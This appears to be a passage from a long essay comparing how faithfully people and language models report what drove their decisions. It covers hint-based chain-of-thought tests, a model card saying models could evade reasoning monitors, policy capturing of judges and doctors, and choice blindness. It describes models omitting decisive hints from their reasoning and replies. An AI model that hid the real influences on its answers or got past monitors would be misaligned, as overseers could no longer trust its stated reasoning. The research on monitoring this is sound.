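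The same model can score very differently in two studies. R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints that swayed it in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that Young's hints were more explicit, that the developer may have updated the model, and that Sonnet applied a broader standard than Chen's grader. Because a disclosure rate depends on the hints and the grader as well as the model, it makes little sense to quote the rate without describing all three.

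The models disclosed social cues least often and rule-breaking ones most often, although Young had expected the metadata and grader hints to go unmentioned most. Perhaps training teaches models to flag wrongdoing, which would make them more likely to mention a stolen answer key than a professor's opinion. The wording probably matters too, because Young's unethical hint told the model outright to use the stolen answer, and that is harder to leave unmentioned than a remark about what somebody believes.

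Larger models did not disclose more. GPT-OSS-120B, which uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, had the second-highest disclosure rate at 84.9%, ahead of models that use several times as many. The newer model disclosed more than the older one in both the DeepSeek and the Qwen families, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Young also found no consistent relation between how long a model's reasoning usually runs and how often it discloses hints. Chen and colleagues compared longer and shorter chains from the same model, so the two findings don't conflict.

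### The reasoning and the final answer

Many users read only a model's reply, not the chain of thought before it. Young searched the chains of thought and the replies for words that referred to the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such words, but only 28.6% of the replies did. The figures were 93.0% and 0% for GPT-OSS-120B, and 95.5% and 72.5% for R1.

Young describes this as systematic suppression, which is probably too strong. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of one letter and a line of explanation leaves little room to mention the professor. Some models may just write short replies, or may have learned habits about what to include, like the Chinese judges who didn't cite precedent. Either way, someone who reads only the reply will miss most of the hints, including many that the model had written about a moment earlier.

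None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, but OpenAI has evaluated one that was nearly that strong, GPT-6 Astra. Its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a reader can monitor its chain of thought. OpenAI adds that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though the evidence so far comes largely from tests that instructed the model to try. Hint tests belong to the "intervention" type, one of three types in OpenAI's suite of 13 monitorability evaluations, so the overall decline doesn't show how often Astra would mention a professor's hint.

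### Which answers get counted

A hint test counts only the answers that the hint changed. In Young's study, the share of answers that hints changed ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The test therefore evaluates each model on a different set of questions, probably those where its original answer was least certain, so comparing models partly means comparing those sets.

The filter also hides how often a model follows hints. By Sonnet's grading, Qwen3.5-27B had a much higher disclosure rate than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%), but it followed hints about twice as often. Multiplying each model's rate of following hints by its rate of not disclosing them gives roughly 14 undisclosed switches per 100 hinted runs for both models. An overseer worried about undisclosed influence should care about this combined rate at least as much as the disclosure rate.

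Researchers have to filter cases somehow, because they can't test whether a model disclosed an influence without first showing that there was one. Repeated runs show this better than a single pair of runs, one with the hint and one without. If a model picks C, the hinted answer, in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for at least three-quarters of the C answers in the hinted runs. Researchers can then drop questions on which the hint barely changes how often the model picks the hinted answer, though that may leave few questions to study.

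Using only wrong hints also restricts which cases are studied, and may overstate how often models disclose a hint's influence. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Experimenters prefer wrong hints because a switch from a right answer to a wrong one is hard to explain except by the hint. But disclosure rates from wrong hints may not carry over to everyday use, where people presumably give helpful hints more often than harmful ones. Evidence about everyday use has to come from studies of models without any planted cue.

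### When a hint seems too trivial to mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Similarly, a student who glances at a professor's opinion before working out a physics problem might reasonably leave that opinion out of the written solution. A model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to compress and select.

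The hints in these tests did affect the answers, however, because researchers count only answers that changed when the hint appeared. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint therefore leaves out what decided the answer. Whether that matters depends on the reader. Suppose a doctor types in her own diagnosis and asks a model to assess it. If the model agrees, and its reasoning discusses only the symptoms, she may count this as a second opinion when it partly repeats her own. She would want to know that the model would have answered differently if she hadn't included her diagnosis.

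The objection is stronger for multiple-choice exam questions. A model can copy a letter from the prompt without mentioning it, which may make it unusually easy to leave the hint out of the stated reasoning. Results differ for hints that a model can use only by working through them in writing, and those results bear on whether written reasoning changes the decision.

Zaman and Srivastava tried to measure how many of these omissions occur only because the written reasoning is incomplete. They first reproduced the usual finding on three small models: at least 80% of the chains of thought influenced by a hint did not mention it. Then they ran each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. For Google's gemma-3-4b and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. They conclude that the models often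 had the information but left it out of single chains for lack of space.

The arithmetic allows a duller explanation. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

An overseer who reads one chain would still see no mention of the professor 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the charge of cherry-picking and reply that the steady rise with *k* supports their account, but this figure can't fall as *k* grows, because an extra attempt can only add a mention. For two other hints, an answer in the metadata and a pattern of black squares, the three small models' chances hardly rose. They infer that the kind of hint determines whether the model can report it, but a very low chance of a mention per chain would produce the same result. Lack of space as an explanation also fits badly with the finding by Chen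 and colleagues that the chains omitting the hint were longer.

### Omission and concealment

A model that doesn't mention an influence on its answer isn't necessarily hiding it. As with judges, the model might be unaware of the influence or following a convention, though it's less clear what awareness would mean for a model. One example of evidence for concealment would be a chain of thought that includes a plan to keep the hint out of the reply.

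A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint might have had no effect because the hint had already fixed the answer. Or the hint might have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava distinguish these possibilities with causal mediation analysis, which combines questions and chains of thought in different pairings.

Suppose a model gives answer C a probability of 10% when it has the plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question. If adding a hint to the question but keeping the same reasoning raises that probability to 30%, the hint's direct effect, which bypasses the written reasoning, is 20 points. If the model instead has the plain question and the reasoning it wrote when it had the hint, and the probability of C is 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. Because the hint is no longer in the prompt, this increase must come from the reasoning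 text.

The professor hint had an indirect effect above zero, through the written reasoning, in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought did not mention the hint. Its direct effect was often about as large. The metadata hint, which states the answer outright, mostly worked directly, while the black squares mostly worked through the reasoning. But in Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the written reasoning made the answer given by the metadata hint less likely.

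In a simpler test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have been contributing to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test passed this one, and among the small models up to 60% did. A weakness of the study is its grader. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. But the results held when the researchers repeated the three-dots test and a related one on chains that contained no hint words.

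These results are evidence that chains of thought affect models' answers, but they don't show that models state in those chains what decided the answer. A model may be moved toward C by its own argument for C, yet it wrote that argument because of a professor it never mentions. Similarly, a judge could find the prosecution's argument more convincing because of an unstated dislike of Vuković.

Some researchers would call this faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the chain of thought. In the typical failure, the answer changes to match the hint while the reasoning stays nearly the same. This definition is useful for finding out whether the chain of thought affects the answer. It is less useful to the doctor in the diagnosis example, who could read every step that led to the answer without learning that her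 own remark had prompted them. The hint test checks whether the model discloses that kind of influence, but failing it doesn't mean the whole chain of thought is worthless.

### The war-crimes appeal given to GPT-4o

Hint tests mostly use exam questions and the experiments on judges used legal disputes, so comparing a 25% disclosure rate with the silence of the 32 federal judges is not a reliable way to tell whether models or judges are more candid. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) comes closest to giving both the same test. It gave GPT-4o the appeal from Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, with the same variations in the precedent and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

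The model's rulings depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant, the reverse of the American judges' rulings. Law students in the same experiment ruled much as GPT-4o did. According to Tech.co's news report *Study*, the model followed precedent in over 90% of cases. Posner and Saran then tried to make it rule more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would decide, and in another version explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but neither worked.

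The experiment compares what influenced the decisions, but it doesn't by itself measure faithfulness, which also depends on the reasons given. The American opinions didn't mention the defendant's character, though it apparently influenced the decisions. If GPT-4o had written an opinion that ignored his character, it would not have omitted an influence, because his character had no effect on GPT-4o's decisions.

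Posner and Saran report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic factors, it invariably dismissed them as legally irrelevant, which agrees with how it ruled. The evidence is thin because it comes from a blog post that Claude drafted from the paper and the two professors lightly edited, and the post gives no count of opinions. An accurate remark about sympathy also wouldn't show that the legal argument in the rest of the opinion produced the ruling.

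Posner himself expressed the same reservation in an April 2026 lecture, summarized in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments but that it's "not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He also noted that models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions. If those opinions leave out what moved the judges, a model trained on them will learn to write convincing opinions regardless of what produces its own rulings.

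Posner and Saran don't consider it a success that sympathy didn't affect the model's decisions. Cynthia Norton and Nancy Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote their view that the "apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They may be right, but a judge who departs from a rule for a good reason can write the reason down. If mercy toward Horvat was wise, the judges should have defended it in their opinions, and a higher court could then have considered whether remorse ought to count.

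In 2026 Posner and Saran similarly compared GPT-5's rulings with those of human judges in a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applied. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while GPT-5 applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

### Running the same case again

A judge who saw both versions of the appeal would recognize the case, but a researcher can give a model the version with Horvat as the defendant and then, in a new conversation, the version with Vuković, and the first ruling has no influence on the second. The researcher can also change only the defendant's character or only the besieged city, whereas Spamann and Klöhn's two files changed both together.

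*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) shows that leading models may side with one party on one run and the other party on the next when asked the same question. If GPT-4o freed Horvat once and convicted Vuković once, the difference could be noise, so the researcher has to run each version many times, which is easy to do. The 45-point gap among the judges had a wide confidence interval, from 16 to 75 points, because there were only 32 judges. The same gap over 1,000 runs of each version would have a margin of error of about four points either way.

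The researcher could then count how many of the opinions from all those runs cite the defendant's character. This would be a proper hint test, with a war-crimes defendant in place of the professor, and it would come closer to measuring faithfulness than either experiment on the appeal did. It would work only if the defendant affects the model's rulings, and Posner and Saran's evidence indicates that this is not true of GPT-4o.

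Rerunning the model still wouldn't show which particular rulings depended on the defendant. A thousand runs show how one model tends to rule on one case, whereas the 32 judges were different people. The reruns also have to use the version of the model that made the original ruling. Young could not be sure that the 2026 test used the same version of R1 that Chen and colleagues had tested a year earlier.

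## Stated priorities compared with priorities estimated from decisions

Spamann and Klöhn could not tell which judges the defendant had swayed, because each judge ruled only once. If one judge decides 50 appeals that differ in several details, a researcher can estimate how much each detail counts for that judge. This method, called policy capturing, uses regression and can be applied to a person or a model. The researcher also asks the person or model how much each factor counted and compares the answers with the estimates. Unlike a hint test, policy capturing can identify a doctor who mentions age but says it mattered only a little, when it decided most of her cases.

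### Fitting the weights

Suppose a family doctor reads descriptions of 100 imaginary patients and rates, from 0 to 100, how likely she would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each. The patients differ in cholesterol, blood pressure and age. The researcher makes these vary independently, because if the older patients always had higher cholesterol, nobody could tell which of the two had moved her. Regression then finds the weights *b* that bring this formula as close as possible to her ratings:

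ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here ŷ is the predicted rating, b₀ is a constant, and the three *x* values are the patient's cholesterol, blood pressure and age. Researchers usually measure every variable in standard deviations so that they can compare the weights. A weight of 0.70 for cholesterol then means her rating rises by 0.70 standard deviations when cholesterol rises by one and nothing else changes.

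Suppose the fitted weights are 0.70 for cholesterol, 0.20 for blood pressure and 0.10 for age. The researcher asks the doctor to divide 100 points among the three factors according to how much each mattered, and she gives them 40, 35 and 25. She ranks the factors correctly, and her stated weights correlate with the fitted ones at about 0.85, but she understates the main factor and overstates the other two. If a patient's cholesterol is one standard deviation above average and their blood pressure and age are each one below, the fitted weights give 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.40, so she is more likely than usual to prescribe. Her stated weights give 0.40 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.20, so someone relying on them would expect her to be less likely than usual to do so.

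A correlation misses this error because it ignores how spread out the weights are. It is also weak evidence when there are few factors. With three factors, random guesses would reach a correlation of 0.85 roughly one time in six.

The weights describe a pattern in her decisions, not how she reached each one. If she considers age only when cholesterol is borderline, the regression still gives age a single weight, averaged over all the patients. But because the researcher varied the facts independently, the weights estimate how much each fact affected her ratings, which is what a faithful account of her priorities should report.

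### Doctors know what they looked at

In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) studied how British family doctors decided whether to prescribe cholesterol drugs, migraine prevention or hormone replacement therapy. Each imaginary patient came with 12 or 13 pieces of information, and Harries used each doctor's decisions to estimate how much weight the doctor gave to each piece. On average, only four pieces influenced a given doctor. The doctors' own ratings of importance matched the estimated weights moderately well, but the doctors overrated certain factors.

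Earlier studies that Harries reviews mostly found the same flat pattern as the example above. In one, 98% of participants said they had used all four pieces of information, but only 26% had. In another, 49 of 89 doctors stated weights that predicted their own judgments less accurately than equal weights did.

Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, tested whether doctors knew their priorities but couldn't express them as numbers. People are generally bad at judging the strength of relationships. Harries cites evidence that they fail to notice correlations of 0.2 or 0.4 in data and describe correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 as small. The researchers therefore asked 32 family doctors to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. The doctors were no better at recognizing the ratings they had given than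 the weights fitted to their decisions. Harries rejected the idea that the doctors had the knowledge and merely couldn't state it, although recognition is an imprecise test because doctors' policies resemble one another.

In a second experiment, thirty doctors chose which pieces of information to uncover before deciding on a prescription. Their ratings of importance resembled the pattern of what they uncovered, but not of what changed their decisions. For example, a doctor might check every patient's blood pressure, and so rate it highly, even though it rarely alters what she prescribes. This suggests that the ratings measured what doctors attended to, which agrees with Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they attended to. It would also explain why stated weights differ so little from one another, since people look at more facts than they use.

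Training may shape the ratings too. Harries found that doctors agreed with each other more in their stated policies than in their fitted ones, as one would expect if they were partly describing what a good doctor does. *Physicians' Tacit and Stated Policies for Determining Patient Benefit* found the same pattern. In that study, 36 Canadian physicians decided whether to refer 32 imaginary heart patients to cardiac rehabilitation, which is known to help after heart surgery, and judged how much each patient would benefit. The patients differed in gender, age, type of procedure, motivation, and whether they had muscle or joint pain. The physicians showed modest insight into their own policies. As a group they judged women less likely than men to benefit, and about one in three physicians seemed unaware of having this bias.

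That result is more useful than a group average because a hospital could, in principle, tell a particular physician about it. But 32 cases are few for judging an individual. If the five facts vary independently and together explain 70% of the variation in a physician's judgments, each weight has a standard error of about 0.11. A gender weight would have to exceed roughly 0.22 for anyone to be confident it wasn't zero, so some physicians on either side of the line are probably there by chance.

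### Magistrates who misidentified their main reason

When a case is adjourned, English magistrates, most of them part-time volunteers without law degrees, decide whether the defendant goes free, goes free with conditions, or waits in custody. In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) had 81 magistrates decide 27 imaginary cases that differed in nine facts. Some of these facts, such as the seriousness of the offense, are relevant under bail law. Dhami counted others, including the defendant's gender and race, as "extra-legal".

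Twenty-seven cases are too few for a regression with nine factors. Dhami instead compared three simpler models, and the Matching Heuristic did best overall. It checks facts in order of importance and predicts conditions or custody as soon as it finds one that counts against the defendant. If it finds none after a set number of checks, it predicts unconditional release. For three-quarters of the magistrates, the best version checked only one fact.

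The magistrates also ranked the nine facts by importance. Their rankings barely matched the model's. The average rank correlation was 0.09, and only one of the 81 correlations was statistically significant. This comparison is rather harsh, because if a magistrate really used a single fact, the model's order for the other eight is mostly noise, and even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't reproduce it. A fairer test is whether the 61 magistrates for whom the model needed only one fact ranked that fact first. Thirteen did, compared with about seven if they had picked at random.

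The magistrates ranked the legal facts higher than the Matching Heuristic model did, and the extra-legal facts lower. The model relied on gender for 14 magistrates and on race for five, although four of those five were harsher on white defendants. These figures may understate how self-aware the magistrates were. The model predicted 66% of decisions correctly on seven further cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The imaginary defendants included more men than women, which could have made gender look important because of how the model chooses facts. If the model picked the wrong fact for a magistrate, that magistrate's correct report would count as a mistake.

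Dhami later studied bail decisions in two working courts. According to *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, a simple heuristic again predicted the decisions better than a model that weighed all the evidence. The courts were "passing the buck" by following what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. Those earlier decisions had no significant relation to the characteristics of the case, so if a bench gave the seriousness of the offense as its reason, it would have been citing something that had little influence on its decision, even indirectly.

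Burglars did better on a similar test. In *Simply criminal*, they judged whether houses were occupied, and the Matching Heuristic again predicted their decisions well. Most of them correctly named the presence of a vehicle as the fact that mattered most in the models of their decisions. This may be because nobody has told burglars which facts to consider, whereas magistrates have learned which facts should count and can list them without relying on them.

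### Choosing homes and movies

The best evidence that people know their priorities comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In its five studies, 723 Americans (the deciders) each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies, and another 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen. A table described the options on nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby, or a movie's plot and dialogue. Afterward the deciders reported how much each attribute had mattered.

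For each participant, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine weights fitted to the choices. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. They also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which, unlike the correlation, captures the kind of flattening in the doctor example. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for movies.

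Few people in the field would have expected this result. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average.

Like Nisbett and Bellows, Morris and colleagues tested for privileged access. They paired each of the 421 observers with a decider, showed the observer all of the decider's choices, and paid the observer for accuracy. The deciders got no accuracy bonus, but their average correlation was still 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for movies.

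The deciders may have had private information other than introspection, such as memories of apartment hunting or an existing belief that they hate small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the deciders' accuracy, because people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the decider demographically. But they concede that their data can't rule this out.

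The deciders knew more about their priorities than another person could work out by looking at their choices, but this does not show that they knew something nobody could infer. The fitted weights come from the choices alone, so an overseer with a computer and a hundred comparable decisions can estimate them without asking anyone. Self-reports are most useful when there are only a few decisions, or when the cases differ too much to compare.

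### Why shortcuts matter

Earlier studies generally assumed that people weigh every attribute and add up the results. Morris and colleagues tested this for each person and found that only 40% chose that way. The rest used one or more shortcuts. Some relied on a single attribute, some gave equal weight to every attribute they cared about, and some considered which option was better on an attribute but not by how much.

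An accurate report can look wrong if the researcher assumes the wrong decision method. Suppose a renter always takes the larger home. If the larger homes in her 100 choices happened to have slightly better kitchens, an ordinary regression may assign some weight to kitchens. She truthfully says that she considered only size, but the researcher rates her report as less accurate because it leaves out kitchens. A model that allows for single-attribute choosers gives size a weight of 1 and everything else 0, which matches her report perfectly.

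This also makes high scores easier to get, because someone who chooses by a single attribute only has to name it to get a correlation of 1. About half of the people choosing homes did this, but only 15% of those choosing movies. Without them, the average correlations fall to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, so these easy cases account for only a small part of the result. People found it harder to report their method than their weights. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts from six options, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

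Better modeling probably doesn't explain why home renters did so much better than doctors and magistrates. Dhami's model was itself a shortcut, fitted to each magistrate separately, and it still matched the magistrates' stated priorities poorly. Harries also tested and rejected the idea that the doctors' apparent lack of insight came from assuming that they added up weighted factors.

The differences in setting probably matter more. Morris and colleagues told the deciders at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and made them wait seven seconds before each choice. They always laid out the attributes in a table, and asked their questions straight after the last choice. This should help people remember what they attended to. A magistrate learns about a defendant from speeches and a file, often in a hurry, and may explain the decision later.

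There is also nothing wrong with preferring a big kitchen, whereas a physician who admits to referring fewer women to rehabilitation is admitting a fault. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may avoid learning about their own social biases, or may know of them and prefer not to say. A useful test would be to give magistrates 100 bail cases in the same format, with the same instructions. If their reports became accurate, ordinary working conditions would explain the earlier inaccuracy. If their reports were accurate about everything except gender and race, the explanation would be what magistrates can comfortably admit, to themselves or to others.

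### Teaching a model hidden preferences

Researchers have to discover how much weight a person gives each attribute of an option, but they can instill weights of their choosing in a language model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They invented 100 characters who each made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

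They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed, for instance, which condo Macbeth would take, but never the weights behind the choice. Afterward the models chose between new pairs of options, and a regression on those choices estimated the weights they had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model.

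In separate conversations that did not show its earlier choices, each model reported how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models before fine-tuning. Because the weights were random and the earlier choices were not shown, the models could not have worked out the weights from common sense or by rereading those choices.

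Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report more accurately by giving them the correct weights for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also tried 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for whom the models had not been trained to have particular preferences and relied on what they already associated with each character. The same training in reporting raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

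The last result matters most for oversight, because the preferences people want to know about are usually ones that nobody deliberately gave the model. It is also the easiest to explain without assuming that the models have self-knowledge. A model's untrained idea of what Jean Valjean wants from a cereal is likely to be fairly conventional, so another model, or a person, might guess it just as well. The training might also have taught the models how to express a weight as a number between −100 and +100, which would improve their scores even if they knew no more about themselves. Having another model guess the same weights, as the observers did in the study of homes and movies, would help to settle this, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

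Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, even when they reported the hidden weights. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also train it to say that it likes low ceilings, without it ever examining how it chooses. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know the weights, but it matters a great deal if further training could change the model's choices without changing its reports.

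Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with the people in Morris's study, for whom they give a best average correlation of about 0.80. But that figure is an average of each person's separate correlation, whereas the models' figures pool all the characters and attributes. The closest human equivalents are standardized regression slopes of 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for movies. Compared with those slopes, the trained models did about as well as people choosing homes, and the untrained models did about as well as people choosing movies, or slightly worse.

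Plunkett and colleagues asked about each attribute directly, so their results are compatible with the low disclosure rates in hint tests. A model could accurately describe a factor's influence when asked and still leave that factor out of its written reasoning.

### Comparing a model with an outside explainer

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared a model's predictions about its own behavior with an observer's, which the study of hidden preferences had not done. In one experiment, they gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end, then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be. They also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, to make the same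 predictions about Qwen.

With this training, the copy of Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Without it, Qwen was exactly right only 9% of the time. It predicted a change in fewer than one case in ten, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. So the untrained model was bad at recognizing a hint's influence even when asked about it directly, and training largely fixed this.

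Li and colleagues ran a similar test inside the model. While Qwen completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", they replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a sentence about Rome and recorded whether the answer changed. The copy of Qwen again predicted the results better than Llama did.

| Who made the decisions | What the explainer had to report | Explaining itself | Explained by another |
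|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (Morris and colleagues) | Weights on nine attributes | Correlation of 0.80 | 0.63 |
| People choosing movies (Morris and colleagues) | Weights on nine attributes | Correlation of 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B (Li and colleagues) | Effect of removing a hint | 83% exactly right | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B (Li and colleagues) | Effect of replacing internal activity | 64% exactly right | 54% |

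The human and model scores are on different scales, but in each row the one explaining itself does better than the outsider. The reason may differ between humans and models. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas Llama would often give a different answer. This advantage is real, but the copy is just making the decision again, and a researcher who can remove the hint gets the same information more reliably.

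Self-simulation is less help in a third experiment, in which models described what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, such as a feature that responds to the names of cities. Llama's descriptions of its own features matched the reference descriptions better than Qwen's did, and slightly better than those of a Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters. But two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, did equally well. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their internal activity resembled that of the model they were explaining, so the advantage seems to come from similarity. Similarity may help people explain each other too, though the observers who resembled their deciders in age, race or gender gained no advantage from it.

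The explanations in these experiments are also only loosely self-explanations. Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to describe the unchanged original, so the copy is no longer quite the same as the model it describes. They advise anyone using such explanations in high-stakes settings to check them against direct experiments on the model.

### When the ratings are accurate

People report their priorities best when they can see the factors listed separately, pay attention to how they are choosing, and answer soon afterward. They do worse when they aren't following the answer their profession approves. Models can report how much weight they give each factor even when those weights were never given to them in writing, and training on correct reports makes them considerably better at it. This training requires correct answers, which researchers had only because they had set the weights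 themselves or measured the factors' effects.

It is hard to tell whose reports to trust. In the study of homes and movies, people's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how reflective and insightful they were did not predict it. Among Dhami's magistrates, years of experience made no detectable difference to how well a magistrate's stated ranking matched the fitted one.

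All these studies also make reporting easier than it is in a written opinion or a chain of thought, because the researcher supplies the list of factors. A magistrate who has to rank the defendant's gender among other factors can't omit it, as she could when writing out her reasons. A rating question can also lead people to overstate the importance of factors they would have left out of a written explanation. *Simply criminal* found that burglars' open-ended reports matched their decisions better than their ratings did. Before any rating questions, Morris and colleagues asked their deciders to describe in their own words how they had chosen, but they left those descriptions out of the published analysis.

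## Explanations of choices that were imposed or already made

Policy capturing can only estimate what mattered to a person. But an experimenter who secretly swaps someone's choice knows that the reasons the person gives for the swapped option can't be why they picked it, because they picked the other one. Choice blindness means failing to notice such a swap and giving reasons for the option one did not choose. Researchers can also tell a language model that it chose something it rejected, or look inside the model for signs that it had an answer before it wrote any reasoning.

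### Swapped photographs and reversed opinions

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the method in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, a later study of the effect, people missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment.

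Some people mentioned features that only the face in their hand had. Others mentioned features it lacked, which may have been their true reasons for preferring the face they first chose. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes, in reviewing the earlier work, that reasons for swapped and unswapped choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were. This may be because people also make up reasons for their ordinary choices, or because short remarks about faces are too similar for such measures to distinguish.

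In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the same thing with moral opinions, using a survey that reversed some of people's positions after they had stated them. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed between 33% and 50% of the reversals at the time. People who missed a reversal then defended the opposite of what they had just said. Wu also cites evidence of lasting effects. People's later choices shifted toward the faces they had been tricked into defending, and reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. A made-up reason for one choice may therefore influence later ones.

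### People who noticed but said nothing

These experiments count a swap as missed if the person doesn't mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice more than they report. The researchers had 41 people choose between color photographs on a computer. In eight of the 30 trials, the screen then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before people explained their choice. People objected to 56% of these swaps. After the researchers revealed the trick, people picked out more than four-fifths of the swaps they hadn't objected to, and they rarely picked an unswapped trial.

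Ten of the 41 had never objected. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the pictures anyway. People's pupils, which widen with surprise, widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they didn't object.

Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps covertly. It is good evidence about their own experiment but applies less well to Johansson's, where people objected to only 13% of swaps. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the test with faces, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. A person's pupils might also react to a mismatch the person never consciously notices.

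Forgetting doesn't seem to explain choice blindness either. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked. The experimenters later showed them three of their ratings, each altered by three points on a ten-point scale, and asked them to explain each one. People missed about 41% of the alterations. But when they tried to recall their original ratings shortly afterward, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

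Someone who notices a swap and plays along is not confabulating, although a reader could not tell that from the explanation.

### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. In patients who had this surgery, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues could give one half information that the other lacked. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand.

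*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a well-known experiment in which the left half of a patient's brain received a picture of a chicken claw and the right half a snow scene. Asked to point to related cards, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow. He nevertheless replied that it was simple, because the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* recounts another case, in which experimenters showed the words "stand up" to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient stood, and explained that he had needed to stretch.

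In these cases the experimenters knew the real cause and knew that the speaker had no access to it. The speakers gave explanations that an onlooker might have guessed, which fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people infer the causes of their own behavior.

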